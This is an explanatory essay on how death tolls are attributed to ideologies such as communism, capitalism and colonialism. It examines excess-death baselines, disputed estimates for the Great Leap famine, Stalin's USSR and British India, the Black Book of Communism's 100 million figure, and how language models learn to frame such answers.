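# Attributing historical harms to ideas in the answers of AI systems

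## What people ask when they ask how many an ideology killed

Historians, politicians and ordinary readers often attribute deaths to ideas such as communism, capitalism, colonialism or a religion. The best-known example is the question "How many people did communism kill?" People also ask "How many people did capitalism kill?", and supporters of each system tend to ask about the other. For a long time people looked for the answer in books, newspapers and encyclopedias. Many now ask a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a computer program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text.

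In the United States, the question about communism has something like an official answer. The White House's *Anti-Communism Week, 2025* (2025), a presidential proclamation, put the dead at more than 100 million, and the White House renewed the observance in *Anti-Communism Week, 2026* (2026). Fact-checkers at Africa Check examined the same figure in *Did over 100 million people die under communism during the 20th century?* The title refers to people who died under communism, but the article considers whether communism killed them, which is a different question. Writers have also asked about the deaths caused by capitalism. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, published *When Will Capitalism Answer for Its Crimes?* (2018) in reply to a critic of socialism, whom the writer accused of caring only about "body counts".

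Both questions look like requests for a number, but each of them contains five:

- How many people died?
- Which of those deaths belong in the total?
- Did the doctrine cause them?
- Who is to blame?
- How does the total compare with the total for another ideology?

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Demographers can use censuses, registers and archives to estimate a death toll, the number of people who died in an episode or under a government, without establishing why they died. Archives can't show whether soldiers killed in a civil war or prisoners who caught typhus in a camp belong in an ideology's total. That requires an attribution rule, which states which deaths, places, years and kinds of link count. Whether the doctrine caused the deaths is a factual question, but a hard one, because the answer depends on what would have happened without the doctrine. Blame is a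 moral judgement and depends on what people knew and intended. A comparison is subject to the uncertainties in all the earlier steps, and it is worthless if it applies one rule to communism and another to capitalism.

Suppose that Ruth and Peter have read the same book about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's 1958 campaign to force the pace of Chinese farming and industry. Both accept that the famine that came with it caused about 30 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected at a stated normal death rate. Ruth counts all 30 million, while Peter counts only the people whom officials beat to death or starved as a punishment and attributes the rest to a failed policy. Ruth thinks that collective farming caused the famine, and she points out that the *Communist Manifesto* demands an end to private property in land. Peter thinks that false harvest reports and a muzzled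 press caused it, and that a dictatorship of any creed could have had both. She blames the party and those who preached its creed, while he blames Mao and the provincial leaders who hid the bad news. They also disagree about capitalism. Ruth can find no single famine of that size in a market economy, but Peter answers that ordinary hunger and untreated disease killed millions of people year after year in poor market economies, and nobody gave those deaths a name. A chatbot that replied "about 30 million" would not address any of these disagreements.

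### Doctrine, movement and regime

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "communism", which can refer to a doctrine, a movement or a regime. The doctrine is a set of ideas, such as common ownership of land and factories. The movement is the people who have organised around those ideas in parties, unions or guerrilla armies. A regime is a government that professes them.

"Communism killed" can be a claim about regimes, a movement or a doctrine. If the speaker means regimes, the claim is about acts such as the Soviet state's executions and its use of labour camps. If the speaker means the movement, the claim also covers the Shining Path, Maoist guerrillas who killed thousands of Peruvians without ever governing Peru, as well as the many communists who never held power or hurt anyone. If the speaker means the doctrine, the claim is that the ideas lead to mass death when people act on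 them. This is by far the strongest claim, because it also applies to future governments.

Writers shift from one meaning to another, often within a few lines. The 2025 proclamation opens with "one of history's most destructive ideologies", and two sentences later attributes the 100 million deaths to "regimes". In a November 2020 message for a similar occasion, the White House (2020) used the same number for lives "claimed by communism". The shift matters because a death toll comes from the records of particular governments. To attribute the deaths to the doctrine, someone has to show that the ideas made the difference, and that civil war, poverty, dictatorship as such or the character of one ruler would not have been enough.

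The Swedish government asked the Forum for Living History, a public agency, to inform people about "communism's crimes against humanity", and the agency commissioned a review of the research. In that review, *Crimes against humanity under communist regimes* (Karlsson and Schoenhals, 2008), Klas-Göran Karlsson dropped the phrase "crimes of communism" as misleading and wrote of the crimes of communist regimes. He argued that an ideology is a system of ideas and cannot commit a crime, but that individuals, collectives and states can, and that those that called themselves communist did.

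He is right that a doctrine commits no crimes. It is not an agent, so no one can put it on trial. But it may still have caused deaths, just as smoking kills people without committing a crime.

Karlsson also asked whether the story of these crimes should begin with Marx, with the reshaping of Marxism in Russia, with the Bolsheviks' seizure of power in November 1917, or with Stalin. He doubted that anyone could settle this for good, because the answer depends on where historians decide to look. Their choice also affects what they judge, since a history that starts with Marx treats the doctrine as a possible cause, while one that starts with Stalin is mostly about a ruler and his state.

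The three terms fit capitalism less well. It has defenders, but few parties or armies have organised under its name, and the word usually refers to a way of running an economy that monarchies, democracies and military dictatorships have all used. As Africa Check noted, many countries that call themselves capitalist also provide free public healthcare and welfare benefits, and one can dispute whether North Korea and China are socialist, as they say they are. A list of governments that profess a doctrine will therefore differ from a list of governments that practise it. Colonialism was first of all a practice, and its defenders justified it with several doctrines.

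Ideologies can still be compared, but whoever compares them has to use the same meaning for both. A common mistake in popular arguments is to judge one system by what its governments did and the other by what its founders hoped for.

### Causing, being responsible, inspiring and justifying

Even when two people have settled what they mean by "communism", "killed" can still describe four different links between an idea and a death.

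Something causes a harm if it makes a difference to whether the harm happens. A law that takes so much grain from a village that the villagers starve causes their deaths, whatever its drafters believed. A person is responsible for a harm if they are answerable for it. An official who knows that people are starving and keeps a full granary locked is responsible for their deaths, even though a drought started the famine. A doctrine inspires a harm when people draw from it the aim or the zeal to act. If a student reads a pamphlet about enemies of the people and then volunteers for a firing squad, the pamphlet inspired him, even if its author didn't want anyone shot. People use a doctrine to justify a harm when they present the harm as right or necessary in its terms. A commander who would have shot his prisoners anyway to save food, but reports that they were class enemies, is using a doctrine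 to justify the killings.

Some of these links can hold when others don't, and people who argue about ideologies often answer a charge of one kind with a defence against another. A writer for Quillette (2025), who attacks communism as an evil ideology, reported that people often reply that the communists "meant well". Good intentions may reduce someone's responsibility, but they don't show that the policy did not cause the deaths.

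Intent matters even more in law. Karlsson and Schoenhals point out that the United Nations Genocide Convention requires a specific intent to commit genocide, but that scholars often have good reason to study how violence builds up step by step in a militarised society, without a single plan behind it. A historian can therefore conclude that a government caused a catastrophe without deciding whether its leaders committed genocide.

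Karlsson stressed justification as the link between ideology and crime. He wrote that communist ideology placed crimes in a setting that made them look acceptable, "even necessary and good", to large parts of the population. Political scientist Leader Maynard (2014) took a similar approach to atrocities against civilians in general in *Ideologies and Mass Violence*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "justificatory mechanics". If soldiers would have refused an order without the justification, it was also one of the causes. Karlsson also describes people who later defended past crimes as unavoidable steps towards an ideal society. A defence that someone first thinks of thirty years afterwards cannot have caused those crimes.

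All claims about causes rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. "Collective farming caused the famine" implies that without collective farming there would have been no famine, or a much smaller one. Nobody can rerun China's history from 1958 with private farms, so historians can only argue from comparisons, documents and what they know about how famines work, which support some counterfactuals far better than others.

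### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model gets its answers to such questions from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the developer feeds it an enormous body of text. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the fragment that did come next more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal of history, roughly in proportion to how much people wrote about each part of it. When thousands of web pages repeat a round number, that number becomes a likely ending for a sentence about the victims of communism. At this stage, it makes little difference whether a thousand authors checked the number or one did and the others copied it.

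In the second stage, called training by reward, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from a second model, the reward model. The computer scientist Jonathan Stray explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that this model has learned to predict which of two answers a human rater would choose. In mathematics or computer code, a program can check whether the answer is right, but no program can check who is to blame for a famine. On a question like that, the reward depends on what the raters or their guidelines treat as accurate and fair, and a fluent paragraph with a wrong attribution may score well.

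Neither stage guarantees that a model will be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about seventy of them. Researchers can test a model in the same way on the dates of treaties, but they can't directly test it on claims like "the famine would have happened anyway", because no one will ever find out whether such claims are true.

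An author who gets these things wrong misleads the readers of one book, and other historians can check the footnotes and publish a reply. A few AI models answer very many people in private conversations, often in a single paragraph and without stating a rule for which deaths they count. One model's habit of writing "communism killed" where "died under communist regimes" would be safer can therefore reach more readers than any history book. Stray thinks it almost certain that people will soon get most of their information about the world from AI systems. He also warns that accuracy alone will not protect them, because a writer can mislead with true facts by leaving some out, picking convenient examples or framing them to suit one side.

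Some experimental evidence suggests that this happens with history. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to departments of ethnic studies. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, written either in its default style or with a liberal or conservative framing requested by the researchers. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average score was 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, 3.57 for readers of the default summaries, 3.67 for those given the liberal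 framing and 3.36 for those given the conservative one.

A tenth of a point is a small shift, and the researchers found no significant effect of the default summaries when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. Both events were American, and neither is the kind for which people compile death tolls. Still, no one had asked the model to persuade anybody. In AlphaGalileo's press release *AI's hidden bias*, senior author Daniel Karell said that the effects were modest but "could compound" for people who use chatbots often. That is a guess, since the experiment measured opinions only once, right after the reading.

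A famine can probably be framed in more ways than a strike can. A writer could accurately say that 30 million people died because Mao's government put communist doctrine into practice, or that 30 million died after officials lied about the harvest. Ruth would accept the first account and Peter the second, but someone new to the subject who read only one couldn't tell that there was a disagreement.

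## How deaths are counted and why estimates differ

To calculate a death toll, researchers either count the deaths recorded in execution registers, camp reports and lists of names, or estimate excess deaths from censuses, surveys and overall death rates.

A count of recorded deaths is usually a minimum, because many deaths are never recorded. Officials in Gaza had registered 67,160 deaths by October 2025, but the war had wrecked much of the administration and thousands of bodies still lay under the rubble. According to Population Europe, a network of research centres, demographers in Spain and Germany estimated that about 115,000 people had died violently in the first two years of the war, with an uncertainty interval of 104,000 to 129,000.

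Estimates can also be too high. In 1958 the West German government compared population figures from before and after the Second World War and concluded that 2.2 million Germans had died during their flight and expulsion from eastern Europe. After German records became public in 1987, some historians counted the confirmed deaths and put the total at about 500,000. The German Red Cross still stands by the higher figure.

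The methods also measure different things. A register of executions lists people whom somebody killed. Excess deaths include everyone who died earlier than expected, whether from a bullet, hunger or typhus, and the total can't show how many died of each cause or whether anyone was murdered. Counting all causes together suits the study of famines, because disease has usually killed more famine victims than starvation has, as *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) points out.

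### The excess-death formula

The calculation takes one line:

excess deaths = sum over all years of (observed death rate − baseline death rate) × population

The death rate is the number of deaths in a year per 1,000 people, and the baseline is the rate that the researcher treats as normal. The observed rate and the population have true values, though demographers may measure them badly, but the baseline is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Because the formula multiplies the baseline by the population and the number of years, a small change in it can change the estimate by millions of deaths.

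Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, calculated excess deaths in India under British rule against two baselines. They used death rates that demographers had reconstructed from Indian censuses. The rate rose from 37.2 per 1,000 in the 1880s to 44.2 in the 1910s, with a dip in between, and life expectancy fell from 26.7 years to 21.9. One baseline was India's own rate in the 1880s, and the other was England's average rate in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which was 27.18 per 1,000.

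| Years | Death rate per 1,000 | Excess deaths, Indian baseline (37.2) | Excess deaths, English baseline (27.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–1890 | 37.2 | none, by definition | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–1910 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–1920 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

A reader can check the row for the 1910s using a round population of 300 million. Both calculations start from the same observed rate of 44.2 deaths per 1,000 people a year. The Indian baseline is 37.2, so the excess is 7 per 1,000, or 2.1 million deaths a year and 21 million over the decade. On the English baseline, the excess is about 17 per 1,000, or 5.1 million deaths a year and 51 million over the decade.

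The totals of 50 and 165 million also cover different years. The larger total starts in 1881. The smaller one starts in 1891 because the Indian baseline comes from the 1880s, so that decade can't have excess deaths. For 1891–1920 alone, the totals are 50 million and 138 million.

Sullivan and Hickel chose England as the comparison because the economic historian Robert Allen had argued from wages that living standards in India around 1600 may have matched those in the developing parts of western Europe. They reasoned that if Indians then lived about as well as the English, the two populations may have died at about the same rate. This inference is weak because two populations can earn similar wages and have very different death rates, for instance if one of them lives with more malaria and cholera.

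In their Al Jazeera opinion piece *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, Sullivan and Hickel acknowledged that nobody knows India's death rate before colonial rule for sure, but settled on a total "in the vicinity of 100 million". Neither of their baselines produces that total. On their figures, raising the baseline by one death per 1,000 lowers the forty-year total by about 11 million, so 100 million corresponds to a normal death rate of about 33 per 1,000. They gave no evidence for that particular rate, which is roughly halfway between their two baselines.

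### Roy's criticism and the reply

In *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, the economic historian Tirthankar Roy disputes both the blame placed on British rule and the evidence about India before it. He argues that colonial famines cannot be compared with earlier ones, because the British kept statistics, while the evidence for earlier famines comes from travellers' tales and flattering biographies of kings. If a court writer mentioned only one famine in fifty years, later readers might conclude that there had been only one. Roy also distrusts the old wage figures. The historians who compiled them recorded little about who earned the money or for what work, and almost all the figures come from the northern plains, while the great famines of the late nineteenth century struck the Deccan, a dry plateau further south.

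Roy's other objections concern the cause. In 1877, rainfall was 30 per cent below its long-term average, making it the driest year between 1871 and 1978. The British also ruled the north, but the population there kept growing. Famines in the Deccan stopped after 1900, while the British were still in charge. Roy credits railways, canals, relief codes and cholera control for this, and concludes that the earlier governments lacked the means to cope with drought.

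In *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Hickel and Sullivan replied that Roy disputed the cause of the deaths but not their number. The total covers all of India in good years and bad, so an argument about the Deccan famines doesn't apply to most of it. They also denied that the north had escaped the crisis. The death rate there rose from 41.2 per 1,000 in the 1890s to 47.6 in the 1900s, and it was higher than in the south. The crisis continued after 1900, and 29 to 89 million of the excess deaths, depending on the baseline, came in the next twenty years.

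That answers Roy's point about geography, but it also shows that the total includes much besides famine, such as the influenza epidemic of 1918. Hickel and Sullivan cite an estimate by the historian Mike Davis of some 20 million deaths, which Davis blames partly on hunger after the British requisitioned grain. If that estimate is right, the epidemic accounts for nearly all the excess deaths of the 1910s on the Indian baseline. Influenza killed people all over the world in 1918, so someone who blames colonial rule for the Indian deaths needs to show how many of them a better-fed population would have avoided.

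Another of Roy's points does affect the number. In a reply to another critic, Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), he wrote that demographers disagree about how fast India's population grew before colonial rule, but agree that growth was close to zero and death rates were high. When a population barely grows and few people move in or out, its death rate must be close to its birth rate. If both were 40 per 1,000, the formula would give about 18 million excess deaths for 1881–1920 instead of 165 million. Both rates could have been lower, because a population with few births and few deaths also barely grows, but assuming 40 is no more arbitrary than using a rate from Tudor and Stuart England.

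### The Great Leap Forward famine

Most estimates for the Chinese famine of 1958–61 fall between 15 and 46 million deaths, and the highest reach 55 million. Ó Gráda puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million. Meng, Qian and Yared give 16.5 to 45 million. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* treats as credible both the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng's estimate of 35 million and the historian Frank Dikötter's estimate of 45 million. The figure Ruth and Peter agreed on, 30 million, is near the middle of this wide range.

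The low estimates of deaths in China's famine are based on the government's own statistics. Zhao and Reimondos (2012), in *The Demography of China's 1958-61 Famine*, reproduce the official death rates, which were 10.8 per 1,000 in 1957 and 12.0, 14.6, 25.4 and 14.2 in the years 1958 to 1961. Compared with 1957, the excess is 1.2, 3.8, 14.6 and 3.4 per 1,000, or 23 per 1,000 in total. In a population of about 660 million, that is about 15 million deaths.

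Fifteen million is probably too low, because many deaths were never registered. Zhao and Reimondos note that officials often covered up deaths during the famine and afterwards, and that several independent studies estimate around 30 million deaths. Incomplete registration lowers the estimate even if it was no worse during the famine than before. If officials registered only two in three deaths throughout, the normal and famine death rates were both 50% higher than recorded, and the excess was about 23 million deaths.

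Demographers can estimate deaths without relying entirely on the registers. In 1982 a Chinese survey asked more than 310,000 women about the children they had borne, and a second survey in 1988 interviewed nearly half a million. Researchers can use the answers to reconstruct how many babies were born each year. If they also have a census from before the famine and one from after it, they can add the births to the first population and subtract the second to get the number of people who died between the two censuses. But the surveys miss families in which no woman lived long enough to answer, and those families may have suffered most.

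Estimates also differ because they assume different normal death rates. In a population of 660 million over four years, raising the baseline by one death per 1,000 people a year lowers the toll by about 2.6 million. Dikötter took 10 per 1,000 as normal. If the normal rate was 15, a toll that assumed 10 would be about 13 million too high. Ó Gráda calls 10 implausibly low, because the rate just after the 1949 revolution was probably about 25, and it is hard to see how the new government could have cut it to 10 in less than a decade. He adds that if it did, it had saved more than thirty million lives by then. A critic of Mao who uses a low baseline to support a higher famine toll therefore also has to accept that death rates fell sharply in the years before the famine.

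According to Ó Gráda, Dikötter reached his total of at least 45 million by starting from 32.5 million, the historian Cao Shuji's estimate from local gazetteers, and adding about half again because party archives reported more deaths than the gazetteers did. The archives may well contain deaths that Cao missed, but they don't separate famine deaths from ordinary ones, so the size of the correction also depends on the baseline. Ó Gráda considers Dikötter's figure of at least 2.5 million people beaten or tortured to death a weakly supported guess. Peter, who wanted to count only the victims of violence and punishment, would have to rely on the least reliable numbers in the literature.

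Some of the highest death estimates include people who were never born. The Cato Institute's *There's a mystery in China that's decades old* projects China's population growth up to 1958 forward and finds that the country should have had about 711 million people by 1962. It had about 659 million, or 52 million fewer. But starving couples have fewer children, and a missing birth lowers the population as much as a death does. Subtracting the missing births leaves 36 million deaths. Many of those births were only postponed. Li (2017) includes postponed births in a shortfall of 30 to 33 million births, which it counts separately from 16.5 to 30 million excess deaths.

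Even after that correction, a trend line is a poor basis for estimating a death toll. *Can we estimate crisis death tolls by subtracting total population estimates?*, by Gaddy and Gargiulo, examines a method that researchers have used for the Black Death, the Rwandan genocide and the Chinese famine. They project the population from before and after the crisis and subtract one result from the other. Gaddy and Gargiulo compared this method with better-tested ones, ran simulations, and found that it often misses by large and unpredictable margins. The Chinese case shows why. If the population without the famine would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year than the trend implies, the estimated toll falls by about 10 million over three years.

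A few researchers estimate far fewer deaths than the official data imply, including Yang (2021) in *There Were 2.6–4 Million Deaths in the Three Years of Difficulty*. The government's own death rates imply 15 million excess deaths relative to the 1957 level. For Yang's figure to be right, those rates would have to greatly overstate deaths, whereas most demographers suspect that they understate them.

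### Stalin's rule before and after the archives opened

Historians of Stalin's Soviet Union once lacked data. The government took a census in January 1937 and found 162 million people, although a party congress had predicted 180 million. It declared the results harmful and arrested the people responsible for them. Western historians had to work from émigrés' testimony and gaps between the expected and actual population, and several concluded that Stalin's government had killed 20 million people or more. The demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver objected in 1985 that some of these historians had assumed too many births and so counted children who were never born among the dead, the same mistake made in estimates for China.

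After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, historians could read the government's files. These record 799,455 executions between 1921 and 1953, nearly 682,000 of them in 1937 and 1938. They also record about 1.5 to 1.7 million deaths in the Gulag, the system of labour camps; about 390,000 among peasants whom the government had driven from their farms; and up to 400,000 among the peoples it deported in the 1940s. These recorded deaths total about 3.3 million.

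Files like these have gaps. The historian Anne Applebaum found that camp commanders commonly released prisoners who were about to die, so that the deaths happened outside the camps. Others suspect that the lists of executions leave out people who died under torture before a trial. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos believes that at least six million people died as a result of the camps, but critics reply that her evidence is indirect. Still, such gaps are unlikely to account for tens of millions of additional executions and camp deaths. The archives moved the debate a long way towards the lower estimates.

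Not every estimate has been revised down. Anderson and Silver's probable range of 3.2 to 5.5 million excess deaths for 1926–39 now looks too low, because later research puts the famine of 1932–33 alone at 5.5 million or more.

The famine is also the main reason why totals for Stalin still differ. Most of its victims don't appear in any list of killings. Stephen Wheatcroft classes about one million of the recorded deaths as deliberate killings and attributes the rest to neglect and irresponsibility. Timothy Snyder counts about six million deliberate killings, or nine million if he includes deaths that the government could have foreseen. Robert Conquest, whose book *The Great Terror* had earlier made the figure of 20 million famous, wrote in 2007 of at least 15 million. All three estimates date from after the archives opened. Wheatcroft and Snyder differ mainly in which deaths they call deliberate.

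### Rummel's totals

Many lists of the worst governments in history go back to the American political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who coined the word "democide" for the murder of people by a government. The term covers genocide, massacres and executions, and deaths from hunger or forced labour if the government intended them or showed a reckless disregard for life. It excludes soldiers who die in battle.

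Rummel collected thousands of published estimates rather than working in archives. He sorted them by government and type of killing, noted a low and a high figure for each episode, and chose a middle figure that he thought most likely. The low and high figures added up to a minimum and a maximum for each government, and the middle figures added up to the total that other people quote. He presented these totals as rough approximations. For the Soviet Union between 1917 and 1987, he estimated almost 62 million dead, about 39 million of them from forced labour in the camps and on the way there.

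The archives make Rummel's figure for deaths in the camps very hard to believe. By current estimates, about 18 million people passed through the Gulag between 1930 and 1953, when it was largest. Rummel's figure covers more years, but it is more than twice that number. In 2006 he still maintained that the older, higher estimates of Stalin's victims were right.

His critics include Barbara Harff, who reviewed his book *Death by Government* in 1996, and Tomislav Dulić, who published a study of his Yugoslav figures in 2004. The main complaints are that he gave careless or partisan sources too much weight and that his totals are too high. His method is prone to overestimates because a death toll can't be put below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. If three careful historians estimate that 50,000 people died in a massacre and one exile writes a million, the midpoint of the range is 525,000.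 Ten books that copy one guess can also look like ten separate estimates.

Rummel's total for China shows how a death toll can grow without new evidence of additional deaths. At first he left out the Great Leap famine because he didn't think Mao had intended it. In 2005, after reading a new biography, he decided Mao had knowingly let people starve and added 38 million deaths, which more than doubled the total.

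### Disagreement about data and disagreement about the baseline

How many people the Soviet police shot in 1937 is a question about data. Historians' estimates differed by millions, but most of the disagreement ended when the files became available. The same could happen with the number of deaths in China in 1960 if the government opened more of its records.

In India's case, even a perfect register of every death between 1881 and 1920 would improve only the observed death rates. It would not show whether the baseline death rate to subtract should be 37.2 or 27.18. Better evidence about India before British rule would help a little, because it could show whether people died more often than their ancestors had. But some critics of the empire want to know whether people died more often than they would have under a decent government in 1900, which could have used medical knowledge that no Mughal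 emperor had. Answering that requires a different baseline.

The choice of baseline death rate can reverse a comparison. Measured against its own recent past, China suffered a catastrophe in the famine of 1959–61, while India was slowly improving between 1921 and 1950. But Sullivan and Hickel point out that India's average death rate in those years was higher than China's during the famine, so India looks worse when both are measured against the same standard. They also quote the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen, who used China's normal death rate as a standard for India after independence. Drèze and Sen calculated that India's higher rate led to more excess deaths every eight years or so than the whole Chinese famine.

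Both ways of measuring are legitimate, but a comparison of death tolls should use only one of them. The Al Jazeera article states that British rule in India killed more people than all the famines in the Soviet Union, Maoist China, North Korea, Cambodia and Ethiopia combined. Its figure of 100 million deaths in India depends on a baseline well below any death rate that the censuses found there at the time, whereas researchers usually measure famine tolls from a country's own recent normal rate. Applying the English baseline of 27.18 to China's official figures would leave no excess deaths in the Great Leap famine, because the official rate was only 25.4 even in 1960.

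## Which deaths are charged to an ideology

Someone who had a reliable death toll for every famine, war and purge still couldn't add them up for an ideology without an attribution rule. A complete rule settles five things:

- which governments, parties or armies belong to the ideology
- which kinds of death count, such as executions, camp deaths, famine, war and neglect
- which years and places the total covers
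- what link there must be between the ideology and a death
- whether lives saved count in the ideology's favour

The choice of start or end date can change a death toll by millions. A total for British rule in India that stops in 1920 leaves out the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about 3 million people. A total for Soviet communism that starts with Stalin leaves out the famine of 1921, which killed about 5 million.

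The death toll attributed to an ideology depends just as much on how closely a death must be linked to the government. The toll can include everyone who died early under that government, only the people its policies killed, or only those whom officials killed on purpose. Subtracting lives saved can even offset all of a famine's deaths, as it would for Mao's government if death rates fell as steeply before 1958 as Dikötter's baseline implies.

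Most people who publish totals don't state their rule, and readers have to infer it from the deaths on the list.

### How *The Black Book of Communism* reached 100 million

Africa Check traced the claim that communism killed 100 million people to *The Black Book of Communism*, an eleven-author history of repression that appeared in France in November 1997. In his introduction, the editor Stéphane Courtois, a historian and former Maoist, gave a rough count of the dead: 65 million in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union, 2 million each in Cambodia and North Korea, 1.7 million in Africa, 1.5 million in Afghanistan, 1 million each in eastern Europe and Vietnam, and 150,000 in Latin America. He added about 10,000 people killed by the international communist movement and by communist parties out of power.

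These figures add up to 94.4 million. Courtois wrote of "approximately 100 million", and a paper band around the French edition advertised 100 million dead. Other writers have rounded up again, and the total is now about 6 million higher than Courtois's sum, with no new evidence for the increase. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Century-Old Crime Against Humanity* (2017) repeats the list with 2 million for Africa, and the White House's 2025 proclamation puts the total at more than 100 million.

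Courtois counted deaths from execution, famine, war, deportation and forced labour under every government that called itself communist, from 1917 to the 1990s. He didn't subtract any lives saved.

China and the Soviet Union account for 90 per cent of Courtois's total, so including or excluding Ethiopia or Afghanistan makes little difference. Whether to count famine deaths matters far more. The political scientist Peter Rutland points out in *The Arithmetic of Atrocity* that the biggest numbers come from the famines of 1921, 1932 and 1959–62. Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote the chapter on China, put the Chinese famine at 20 to 43 million deaths. Courtois himself gave 5 million for the Soviet famine of 1921 and 6 million for that of 1932–33. Together the three famines account for 31 to 54 million deaths, so excluding famine would reduce the total to between 40 and 63 million. Nobody can be more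 exact because, as Rutland notes, Courtois's list of particular crimes has no figures for Maoist China.

The journalist Jasper Becker attributes even more deaths to famine. In a review of Dikötter's book, he puts the toll of famines under communist leaders in China, the Soviet Union, Cambodia, North Korea, Ethiopia and Mozambique at close to 90 million. This is hard to reconcile with other estimates. Even if every death Courtois listed for the Soviet Union, Cambodia, North Korea and Africa had been a famine death, adding Dikötter's 45 million for China would give only about 71 million.

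### Why two of the authors objected

Margolin and Nicolas Werth, who wrote the Soviet chapters, attacked the introduction in the newspaper Le Monde. They accused Courtois of being obsessed with reaching 100 million deaths. Margolin, who wrote the chapter on Vietnam, said he had never mentioned a million deaths there, the figure given in the introduction. He compared Courtois to a prosecutor who piles up charges in the service of a cause.

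They also objected to adding together deaths from such different countries. Davenport (1998), in *Red, the colour of stars and blood*, quotes Margolin asking how anyone could compare two million deaths in four years in Cambodia with 3,000 in forty years in Czechoslovakia. In his view mass crime was only one dimension of communism, whereas Courtois treated it as the key to the whole. Werth said that charging communism with every crime of every communist state was like confronting a liberal with the crimes of every country that claimed to be liberal.

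Courtois told Davenport that his co-authors had seen four drafts of his introduction and conclusion and had attended fifteen meetings over six months. He thought they "got cold feet" when they realised what effect the book would have once it was published. His account may explain the timing of the quarrel, but it doesn't address Margolin's complaint about Vietnam.

Other defenders addressed the substance. The historian Martin Malia, who wrote the foreword to the American edition, rejected as condescending the argument that Asian communism was really something else, such as anti-colonial nationalism. Rudolph Rummel and the historian Mark Bradley have argued that scholars dispute the exact numbers but not the order of magnitude. Scholars do agree on the order of magnitude for many single episodes, but not for the overall total. Published totals range from 10–20 million to 148 million, depending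 largely on the definition.

The historian J. Arch Getty wrote that Courtois had included "every possible death just to run up the score". Andrzej Paczkowski, who wrote the chapter on Poland, conceded that the charge was partly valid, because the book treats people who starved or died for lack of medicine like people whom the police shot. Courtois defended including famine victims on moral grounds, writing that the death of a peasant's child whom Stalin's government deliberately starved was equal to the death of a Jewish child whom the Nazis starved in the Warsaw ghetto. The two deaths are equally terrible, but the argument applies only where a government starved people deliberately, and historians disagree about how many of the famine deaths were deliberate.

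The weakest part of the introduction is the comparison with Nazism, to which Courtois attributed 25 million deaths. The historian Ronald Suny noted that this figure leaves out most of the 40 to 60 million people who died in the Second World War, for which Hitler was arguably more responsible than anyone else. Courtois's count for communism does include deaths in war, so readers can't tell from the two totals which system killed more.

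People kept citing the figure of 100 million deaths under communist regimes after the dispute over it had faded. Quillette's *The 100 Million Killed Under Communist Regimes Matter* (2017) uses the figure in its title, and readers who find it there won't see the objections of the historians whose chapters supplied much of the evidence.

### Covid-19 deaths and rationed insulin

Once a rule includes neglect, the total can include people who never lived under the government in question. *The Coronavirus Cover-Up* (2020), published by the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an American anti-communist charity, refers to the 100 million victims of communist regimes and then states that everyone who had died or would die of Covid-19 "must be included in that count". A notice on the first page says the text doesn't necessarily reflect the foundation's views. But the Daily Caller's *Victims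 Of Communism Memorial Foundation Adds Global Coronavirus Deaths To Its Tally* (2020) reported in April that the foundation had officially announced the addition. The virus had killed just over 95,000 people by then. The same rule would since have added millions more, most of them in countries without a communist government.

The foundation argued that Chinese officials knew by late December 2019 that the virus spread between people, admitted it only on 20 January, and silenced doctors in the meantime. It called the deaths "entirely avoidable", but also wrote that an earlier warning would have "significantly reduced" the harm. The second claim is much easier to defend, and it supports attributing only some of the deaths to the cover-up.

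It is also doubtful that communism is to blame for the cover-up, because other kinds of governments have hidden epidemics. During the First World War, censors in several warring countries, including democracies, kept bad news about influenza out of the newspapers. If a cover-up makes a government's ideology responsible for a pandemic, then liberal democracy is responsible for some of the influenza deaths of 1918.

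Critics of capitalism use equally broad rules. The writer in Jacobin counts diabetics who die because they ration expensive insulin, and poor and non-white people who die of polluted air. He attributes these deaths to the way society distributes property rights, and adds that one could extend the list indefinitely. His rule is too broad, because it charges each system with almost all the avoidable deaths that occur under it. Nearly every early death in a market economy has some connection with who owns what, just as nearly every early death in the Soviet Union had some connection with the state plan.

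### India's ordinary years and China's famine

Drèze and Sen's *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) compares sudden and everyday deaths. India and China were both very poor around 1950, with a life expectancy of about 40 years. By the mid-1980s, life expectancy was in the middle to upper 60s in China but only in the 50s in India. Of every 1,000 children born, 47 died before the age of five in China and 154 in India.

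Drèze and Sen then compared the overall death rates, which were 12 per 1,000 people in India and 7 in China. The gap of 5 per 1,000, applied to India's 781 million people in 1986, gives 3.9 million extra deaths a year. The eight years that Sullivan and Hickel quote come from dividing the highest estimate Drèze and Sen cite for the Chinese famine, 29.5 million deaths, by this annual figure. A lower estimate of 23 million gives about six years.

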